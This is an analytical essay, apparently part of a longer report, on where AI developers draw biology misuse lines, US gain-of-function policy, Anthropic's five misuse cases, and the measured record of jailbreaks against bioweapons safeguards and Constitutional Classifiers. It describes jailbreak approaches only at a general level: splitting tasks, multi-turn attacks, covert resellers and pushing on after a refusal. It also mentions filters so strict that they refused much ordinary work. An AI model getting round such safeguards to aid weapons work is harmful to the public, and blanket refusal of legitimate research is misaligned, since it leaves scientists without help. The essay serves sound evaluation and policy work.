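Fingerprint matching cannot detect an image that a model has just generated, because there is no earlier copy to match. A classifier has to judge the picture itself, so people can again disagree about some verdicts. Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18, whatever the local law, and extends its ban to fiction and role-play. But an invented figure has no date of birth, so its age cannot be checked. Two reviewers who agree completely about child abuse may still disagree about whether a synthetic figure depicts a 17-year-old or a 20-year-old.

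Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding more than they need to. Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content, so it can block the image without deciding how old the figure is. OpenAI's policy has no general ban on sexual content involving adults, so the company has to draw the line by apparent age. In biology, the equivalent would be to refuse the whole subject, and Anthropic came close to doing that when it launched Fable 5. Many adults would find it inconvenient to lose explicit images, but a vaccine laboratory that can no longer use the model for research has a much stronger complaint.

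## Where the line runs in biology that serves both medicine and weapons

A developer that doesn't want its model to refuse every biology question has to decide which ones it should answer. Most questions near that line involve dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, gave the standard example in The Irish Times: people need the same information to make an antidote or a vaccine as to make a bioweapon.

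The label "dual-use" proves little by itself. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post by an anonymous biologist, argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict one must show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. That demand is fair, and the case for restricting some biology can meet it, because a pathogen that spreads from person to person can kill far more people than its maker could reach. Most biology has nothing to do with such pathogens, and the difficulty is identifying the requests that do.

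### Three reasons the line is unclear

The line is hard to draw partly because the rule forbids "meaningful" help with a weapon, and there is no exact point at which help becomes meaningful. A series of a hundred questions could run from how the immune system recognises a virus to an open request for weapon instructions, each slightly more specific than the last. Nearly everyone would answer question 1 and refuse question 100, but nobody could show that question 46 is ordinary biology and question 47 is weapons help. A developer can still pick a cut-off, much as a government sets a speed limit of 70 even though driving at 71 is not suddenly dangerous.

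Another difficulty is hidden intent, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same sentence. Even an honest user may not know what the work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's goal, so even a model that knew their intentions would have judged them harmless.

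The line also depends on context, since an answer that is harmless alone may matter in combination with others. The Frontier Model Forum warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general-purpose AI models and specialised biological tools may together have capabilities that are hard to see when testers examine either one alone. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly notes that AI models, biological datasets and manufacturing are each useful separately but together can turn a digital design into a physical product. Anthropic saw a similar problem in hacking. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller tasks. Theorists have also described this weakness mathematically.

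A developer can deal with vagueness by choosing a cut-off, with hidden intent by checking who the user is, and with context by examining a whole account instead of a single message. None of these remedies can replace the others, because users can still lie about their intent when the definition is precise, and the developer must still decide what a verified scientist may ask.

### From textbook questions to weapons help

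The following series runs from requests that are far from a weapon to requests for one:

1. Textbook biology, such as how a vaccine prepares the immune system.
2. General laboratory skills that ordinary laboratories use every day.
3. Research on a dangerous pathogen with a protective aim, such as weakening a virus for a vaccine.
4. Computer design of new molecules that could turn out to be medicines or poisons.
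5. Research likely to make a pathogen more dangerous, with the stated aim of preparing for a natural outbreak.
6. Open requests for help in making or using a weapon.

Specialists largely agree about the most harmless and the most dangerous kinds of help from AI. Anthropic diverted almost every biology question away from Fable 5 at its launch as a precaution, not because it thought textbook biology was dangerous. The anonymous biologist, who opposes most of Anthropic's restrictions, accepts that a model that jumped from failing school chemistry to organising nerve gas production would be "some cause for concern". Steph Guerra of RAND thinks most people would agree that it is bad if AI can help someone build an influenza virus, and worse if the virus is new.

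Opinions differ on biology that serves both medicine and weapons, most sharply on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The US government now refuses to fund the riskiest such research, while infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Opinions also differ on using computers to design biology. US policy mostly doesn't restrict it, but Anthropic wants to reserve the most capable models for vetted users.

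The right cut-off also changes with the model. In 2025 Anthropic described the weapons safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks. By 2026 it was restricting a wide range of dual-use questions on its strongest models, because it could no longer be confident that those models would be of little use to a sophisticated user. This change didn't require the company to change its values, since a strong model may need to refuse to help with a research plan that a weak model could barely improve.

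### How governments define dangerous research

The Biological Weapons Convention separates lawful from unlawful work by its purpose, so it is hard to apply when the purpose is hidden. American research policy has tried two other methods: listing dangerous pathogens and describing dangerous results.

The older US rules covered "dual-use research of concern", which is research on dangerous pathogens whose results someone could use to make weapons. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), those rules were built around a limited list of regulated pathogens. A laboratory can easily check whether its bacterium is on such a list, but the list misses any pathogen nobody has thought to add. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* raises the same objection to lists of regulated genetic sequences, which can't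 keep up once novel organisms become fairly easy to design.

In 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). The new rules avoided "gain of function", the popular term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, and used "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explained that the popular term was somewhat vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of such research, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance.

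That policy has now gone, along with its predecessors from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces all four and brings back the term "gain of function". It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent, listed or not. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

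- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen.
- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

A separate category, "potential" dangerous research, covers the same seven outcomes but has a lower threshold, because experts need only expect an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The government may fund such a project after an independent board reviews it and concludes that it doesn't belong in the banned category.

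The policy gives no number for either likelihood. An estimated 5 per cent chance that a virus will become more transmissible is presumably non-trivial, but reviewers may disagree about whether it is also substantial, and the project's funding depends on the answer. Reviewers must also weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. The official definition of dangerous research therefore includes a judgement about how much risk a medical benefit is worth.

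ASPR, the office in the US health department that publishes the policy, is more confident. Its web page on the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes it as a "single, clear standard" that replaces complex and subjective rules. Lipsitch disagreed. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His complaint carries weight because he supports the policy's aim. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further and said she thought the policy was meant to put a chill on all infectious disease research.

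In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson 2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson traced most of the seven outcomes to the Fink Report of 2004. He also praised the case-by-case review of grey areas, because no set of lists can cover everything biology will produce.

The funding pause that preceded the policy shows how much can depend on the wording. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and critics doubt that this research belongs in a high-risk category.

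The policy applies to federally funded research and exempts purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance to laboratories. That guidance may make the policy less vague for grant applicants, but AI developers still have to decide largely for themselves what a chatbot may answer.

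### Anthropic's five cases

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the most detailed public evidence so far of requests near that line. The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and did not assert that any of the scientists meant harm.

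The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such research can inform vaccines, and the application suggested that civilians were in charge, but a military institute was to carry out the work. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude in countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developer later used other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

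In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Knowing which changes matter could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create such a strain, which a laboratory accident could release. Because classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design.

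In the third project, a customer of a covert reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on how poxviruses disable the immune system. The applicants planned to show that removing a particular gene weakens the virus, and the project would have been easy to defend before an ethics committee. A vaccine maker could use the finding to decide which genes to remove, but an attacker could use it to decide which to keep. The classifiers let the work through because it explicitly focused on weakening the virus.

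The fourth and fifth cases concerned toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, though some of the molecules could paralyse. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifier intervened little in either project, which Anthropic says was intended, since the classifier is designed to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons.

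In all five cases, the evidence about intent was indirect. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company didn't know whether the chikungunya work was meant for weapons but found a military institution's involvement concerning. Disguised locations are weaker evidence, because a scientist in an excluded country has to hide their location to use Claude for anything. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

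Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but in the case of the two toxin researchers, it said it did so because they had broken its rules on where customers may be located. A customer's location is much easier to establish than their purpose. Volz reported that the company had erred on the side of caution when uncertain. That describes the bans better than the classifiers, which stopped so little in the last three cases, if anything, that the scientists needed no jailbreak.

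Some reactions went well beyond the evidence. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read the findings before publication, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", a label Anthropic had carefully avoided. Others doubted the whole account, including an X user quoted by The National (2026) who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims nobody can verify. The complaint is reasonable, because outsiders cannot check the cases without names or countries, and because the findings support the vetted-access programmes that Anthropic favours. Still, a company interested only in good publicity would probably have left out that a banned operator returned within days.

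Critics also objected to a private company making these decisions at all. According to Common Dreams, US congressman Greg Casar complained that the country was counting on AI corporations to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know that the most powerful models undergo review for serious national security risks. A government review could test a model's abilities and safeguards, but it would not reveal what a particular virologist intends.

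### Disagreement or missing information

People who agree about weapons may still find these cases hard because they disagree about values in the details, such as how much medical research to give up for a little more safety. Another possible explanation is that they lack facts about the user or the consequences, and would lack them even if they shared every value.

A simple calculation separates the two. Let *p* be the probability that a user is an attacker, *B* the good that comes from answering a legitimate user, and *H* the harm that comes from answering an attacker. Answering does more good than harm on average if:

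(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, or equivalently *p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

The probability *p* is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to discover, but the ratio of *H* to *B* depends partly on values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reviewer thinks the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the benefit is good, and another thinks 10,000 times. The first will want the model to answer if *p* is below about 0.1 per cent, and the second only if it is below about 0.01 per cent. If both estimate *p* at 0.05 per cent, the first will want the model to answer and the second will want it to refuse, even though they agree on the facts.

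Now suppose an identity check shows the user to be a vaccine researcher at a known laboratory, and *p* falls to 0.001 per cent. Both reviewers would answer. If the check instead raised *p* to 1 per cent, both would refuse. Better information can thus reduce the number of cases in which the reviewers' different values lead to different decisions, without changing either reviewer's view of what is worth risking.

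Knowing who the researchers are can't settle every disputed case, as the debate over gain-of-function research shows. Reviewers of a grant application usually know who the scientists are and have no reason to think them terrorists, yet specialists still disagree about whether to allow the work. Some of that disagreement is factual, because nobody knows exactly how likely an accident is or how much an experiment will contribute to a vaccine. But two people who accept the same estimates can still differ over whether better preparation for a pandemic justifies a small chance of causing one.

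The hard cases therefore divide as follows:

| Hard case | Would shared values settle it? | Would knowing the user's purpose settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins as possible medicines | No, because the purpose is unknown | Mostly, unless someone later puts the results to another use |
| Weakening a poxvirus | No, because the purpose is unknown | Partly, because others could misuse published results |
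| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Partly, because the size of the risk is uncertain | No, because people object even to honest scientists doing it |
| A harmless-looking part of a larger project | No, because the rest of the project is hidden | Mostly, if the purpose of the whole project is known |
| A question close to a vague cut-off | No, someone still has to choose the cut-off | No, for the same reason |

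Missing information better explains the toxin and poxvirus cases, and disagreement about values better explains much of the dispute over bird flu. Neither explains pure vagueness, because people with the same values and facts would still have to choose whether to draw the line at question 46 or question 47, though they wouldn't much mind which.

Some of the missing information also doesn't exist yet. A government may sponsor a catalogue of venoms for medicine and find a military use for it ten years later, so even a perfectly accurate check today would find an innocent purpose. Biopreparat's junior scientists would have passed an interview for a different reason, which is that their superiors knew the purpose of the work and they didn't.

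A better classifier wouldn't supply the missing information, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, and this counts against the claim that the difficulty is purely technical. Anthropic drew much the same conclusion from the toxin cases. It argued that a classifier that can't identify intent can't both permit the benefits and prevent the harm, so developers should give the strongest biological capabilities only to users they trust. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the procedures that drug companies already use for dangerous materials.

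Vetting users brings back some of the disagreement, now over who counts as legitimate. Guerra wants developers to "precisely define who a legitimate user is", but people who share her aim may disagree on the definition. A hospital researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve may be as harmless as one in Boston. A military virologist may be working on a vaccine for soldiers. A company or government that excludes whole countries or institutions accepts that it will turn away many honest scientists, and how many is too many depends on values.

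## The record of jailbreaks against bioweapons safeguards

Premise 3 of the numbered argument, that enforcement keeps failing, is easiest to test on requests a model should refuse and where neither the user's purpose nor the rule is in doubt. Even for these requests, the published results seem to conflict. Davies remarked that jailbreaking a model looks very easy on Twitter but can look very hard in the companies' own papers.

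Much of the contradiction goes away once "keeps failing" is split into four claims:

1. **Existence:** some jailbreak works on every system, however long it takes to find.
2. **Cost:** finding one takes little time, money or skill.
3. **Accuracy:** the answers it obtains are correct.
4. **Usability:** a novice could use those answers to cause harm.

A single success proves that a jailbreak exists, but someone has to time the attackers to measure how long it takes to find. Checking whether the model's answers are accurate requires an expert or an answer key, and checking whether novices can use them requires novices to try, ideally in a laboratory. A jailbreak that took months to find and produced flawless instructions would count as a failure of enforcement, as would one that took a minute and produced nonsense.

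Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks similarly scores skill at prompting a model separately from skill at hacking, because a method can be easy to use and still give an expert nothing new.

### Whether a jailbreak always exists

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, often in partnership with the companies that make them. In its trends report, the institute says it found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Sometimes its testers didn't need one, because the safeguards covered a subject unevenly and the model answered a malicious request without a jailbreak.

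That is strong evidence that such jailbreaks exist, since the companies cooperated and had reason to want a different result. The testers kept finding new ways past the safeguards over two years, but this doesn't mean that the same weakness stayed open throughout. Davies describes his team finding attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, reporting them, and working with the companies to fix them.

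Fable 5 may be an exception, at least for a time. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), more than 1,000 hours of testing before its June release produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* lists the Institute and the US government among the testers. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak on 30 June, three weeks after the release. But the statement defines a universal jailbreak by the range of cybersecurity abilities it unlocks, so this result is weaker evidence about biology.

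Anthropic thinks that full robustness is probably impossible for any model and that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Failed searches can't prove that none exists, because the next attempt might succeed. Developers and attackers therefore mostly agree that such jailbreaks exist. Anthropic's stated aim is to make jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive to produce.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

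The Institute's most quoted figures come from tests of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert attacked each system until they found a universal jailbreak that made it comply with a high proportion of biological misuse requests. This took about 10 minutes for the older system and over 7 hours for the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

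The times measure different kinds of work. The 10 minutes on the older system included hardly any searching because the tester used an attack that was already public, whereas the tester had to invent a method for the newer system. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from fixing a known vulnerability, which any developer could do, and part from making new vulnerabilities harder to find.

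Most of the seven hours of work only has to be done once. If the inventor publishes the method, the next attacker can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. At a hypothetical rate of £150 an hour, seven hours would cost a little over £1,000, which even a small group could afford. The skill is harder to find, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

The comparison covers two unnamed systems and gives one time for each, so it shows the direction of change better than its size. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". He also warns against assuming that the problem is nearly solved, because his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improved. He thinks developers are still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

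The testing of Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how much further the cost may have risen. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every *T* hours. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then:

e^(−1000 ÷ *T*)

If *T* were 7 hours, that chance would be practically zero. It reaches 5 per cent only when *T* is about 334 hours, so on these assumptions the average time needed was probably above 300 hours.

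The weak point is the assumption that jailbreaks are found at a constant rate per hour of work. If inventing a method takes one expert 50 hours of uninterrupted work, then 200 people who each try for 5 hours will find nothing, although together they spend 1,000 hours. A casual bounty hunter also gets less done in an hour than the Institute does. The result is still evidence against the idea that anyone can break the strongest safeguards in an afternoon.

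### Quick jailbreaks and what they obtain

A month and a half after Fable 5 came out, researchers at Cisco, the American networking company, reported getting past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The highest success rate was 88 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

The five-turn and seven-hour figures can both be right, because the first is the length of a conversation and the second is the time spent looking for a method. Someone could spend seven hours devising an attack that then works in five turns. The standard of success also differed. Digital Trends describes the Cisco researchers as eliciting potentially dangerous answers, whereas the Institute's testers needed one method that worked across a range of malicious requests. A model could fail Cisco's test often and still resist the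 Institute's for hours.

The 88 per cent is also a maximum, so it doesn't show how the typical attempt fared. It also doesn't show how many of the answers were correct, or how much they added to what a search engine would find. Cisco sells AI security products and benefits when customers doubt a model's built-in safeguards. That is a reason to ask how the company graded the answers before treating 88 per cent as a measure of danger, but not a reason to dismiss its finding. The Institute also found that jailbreaks exist.

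Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told The Wall Street Journal that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough. Her conclusion is more modest than the one in the headlines, and Anthropic could agree with it.

According to the Journal's investigation, OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. If so, a similar weakness was still present in 2026, about two years later, after several generations of models and new safeguards. This persistence supports premise 3 better than any single success rate does, although the models that Cisco tested were much more capable and better protected than those of 2024.

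The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how the same screenshots can support opposite reports. Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who claimed to have "liberated" the model, had evidently got it to continue after it had refused. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that nearly all language models share this limitation and that overcoming a refusal leaves the separate classifiers running. The company had three further objections:

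- Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the published outputs at all.
- The outputs it had produced contained only general information from public sources.
- A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got round the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content.

The first objection may be explained by Fable 5 passing sensitive requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, since a hacker could mistake an answer from Opus 4.8 for a successful jailbreak of Fable 5. The second objection would matter most if outsiders could confirm it, because an answer that anyone can look up adds little danger however it was obtained. The wider review could find only misuse that Anthropic's monitoring could recognise.

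Pliny was probably right that a layer of protection had failed, though Anthropic was probably right that it wasn't the most important layer. They disagreed partly over the meaning of "jailbreak". By the end of the month Anthropic was describing the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor, which suggests it had stopped reserving the word for serious cases. The subjects SecurityWeek listed didn't include biology, so the episode is poor evidence about bioweapons safeguards.

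*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a larger outside test, tried four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It made hundreds of thousands of attempts and had three other models vote on every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, but more got through than the overall averages suggested. Using several judges reduces false alarms, but a judge that recognises a forbidden answer may be unable to assess whether the science in it is right.

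### How accurate the answers are

A model that has stopped refusing may still give wrong answers. In discussing its own comparison of 10 minutes and 7 hours, the UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Elsewhere in the same report, the Institute found that its universal jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is more worrying than a high rate of compliance alone, because it means an attacker can get nearly all of the underlying model's knowledge.

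A jailbreak also becomes more valuable as models improve. On the Institute's open-ended biology questions, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques, people with doctorates scored 38 per cent. Models scored about 40 per cent below that in 2022 and about 60 per cent above it in 2025, or roughly 23 and 61 per cent. An attacker may need 40 times as long to break into the newer system and still find the effort more worthwhile. But 61 per cent is still well short of full marks, and an attacker has to know which answers to trust.

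The Journal investigated ordinary use of ChatGPT and found that hundreds of people began asking it about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in summer 2025. Specialists in biology and terrorism later read some of the conversations and, according to Digital Trends, judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges.

Expert review measures accuracy better than a count of refusals does, and these conversations came from real users rather than paid testers. But the experts examined only some of the conversations, so the review doesn't show how often ChatGPT gave dangerous answers. People also ask about poisons for a novel or out of curiosity. Some of the users may have needed no jailbreak, in which case their conversations show a gap in the safeguards rather than a successful attack. The investigation is good evidence that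 accurate answers reached the public, but much weaker evidence that they reached anyone able to use them.

### Whether a novice could use the answers

Experiments have found that models can help novices. In one study by the UK AI Security Institute, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for a virology task. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who used only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

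Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 per cent succeeded with a model. If only 5 per cent had succeeded, the rate with a model would be about 20 per cent. Both effects would be large, but in the second case four in five novices would still fail at the writing stage.

Writing feasible instructions is also easier than carrying them out. The Institute's internal studies found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding may partly reflect motivation, since a determined person would probably ask more questions and work more carefully. The participants only had to do the laboratory work, whereas an untrained attacker would first have to break the safeguards or obtain someone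 else's jailbreak, then do that work without supervision and without attracting attention.

Developers often test a version of their model with its safeguards removed, which shows how much help a perfect jailbreak would give. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in this way for its September 2026 system card. The model's plans were over-optimistic, and its answers played down practical obstacles until someone challenged them. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to question the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward.

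A jailbreak therefore helps people most when they already know a good deal. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they had to rely on their own expertise to ask useful questions. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, biologists without specialist training in plant disease did nearly as well as specialists, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. But these generalists had doctorates and worked alongside experts in using language models.

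SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, reached a similar view of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but had important limitations in judgement and communication. Such experts may pose a more serious threat than novices because they have already overcome the hardest practical barrier.

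The record therefore gives weaker support to the more alarming versions of premise 3. Jailbreaks almost certainly existed for systems up to late 2025, and the Institute has good evidence on the accuracy of the answers they produce. Jailbreaking has come to require much more effort where developers have invested most in safeguards. The experiments show that models help novices with parts of the work, but they don't show that a novice with a jailbreak could make a weapon.

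### Where biology safeguards stood in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the underlying models had become harder to dismiss as a source of help. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 could in Anthropic's view significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, had mixed but mostly strong results on biology:

| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
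| Virology questions that include images | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.221 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening and still works | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens | Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires all 10 |
| Biology experts' rating of the help they received | Median of 2 out of 4 | 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert |

The first two results are the reason to take the model seriously as a source of knowledge, although a high score on questions doesn't show that a user could finish the practical work. The DNA test is the least informative of the four, because Anthropic doubts that the scoring reflects whether a design would work in reality. The company's judgement that the model could help someone with basic training was partly a precaution, because it found it hard to be fully confident. With safeguards in place, Anthropic rates the risk of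 catastrophe as "low, but still not negligible".

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from an exercise that gave teams 16 hours for a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

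Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 couldn't replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon. thezvi agreed but complained that the company hadn't made clear what score would have changed its mind. The criticism is fair, because a series of modest improvements can cross a threshold without any one looking decisive.

The safeguards have improved as well. In offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released in September, significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. This included longer interactions, where OpenAI's models had shown weakness in 2024. The improvement comes partly from new training methods, so it is in the model itself and not only in the classifiers around it.

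According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks stopped harmless work. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both comparing a new model with its predecessor, and a biosecurity agency can't tell from "more robust" or "as robust" how many hours an expert would now need to get past the safeguards.

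## Classifier defences and the contest with attackers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, built specifically to stop weapons jailbreaks, are a partial exception to this vagueness. The company has published how the classifiers work, how long people spent attacking them and what it counted as a successful attack, so outsiders can judge how well they have held up.

### From written rules to a trained filter

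Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first version. The name comes from its constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out what the filter should allow as well as what it should block. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns the rules into a filter in four steps:

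1. Staff write the constitution.
2. A language model with no training to refuse writes questions for every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model makes up new attacks.
4. Engineers train two classifiers on the labelled examples, one to score the user's prompt and one to score the reply. They add ordinary harmless questions to limit false alarms.

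Invented examples make up for the shortage of real requests from weapon makers. They also let staff update the filter quickly for a new threat by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining. But the filter depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the rules. If they misclassify vaccine research, training on more examples generated from those rules will only reinforce the mistake.

After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. During testing, a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised a flag, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the fault. The classifier had flagged the text correctly, and the failure was purely technical and easy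 to fix.

### What attackers achieved in 2025

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people, 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months, according to a cautious estimate from usage logs.

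Nobody won the full prize. In this test, "no universal jailbreak" meant that none of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report contained answers to more than five.

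The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this target because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. His objection is reasonable, since several of those nine reports might qualify as universal jailbreaks if the term means one that works on most requests in a domain, and half the detail is enough.

Anthropic set a high bar because it was worried about novices, who would need correct help at nearly every step of a long process. The best red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, across all their reports combined. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation somewhat overstates the protection, because an attacker may already know some of the steps, can look others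 up, and can retry the ones that fail. On the other hand, some answers scored highly because they were long, so their scores probably exaggerate how useful they were.

A more serious problem was that the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. It showed that a very strict filter is hard to break, but no company could sell a product that refused so many of its users' requests.

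Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, this time about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. No single way of altering the prompts produced answers to all ten test questions, so none counted as a universal jailbreak. However, about 440 prompts worked, and the test did not include human attackers who could learn from failed attempts.

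In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, and that another was borderline. The other two succeeded on all eight without meeting the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak.

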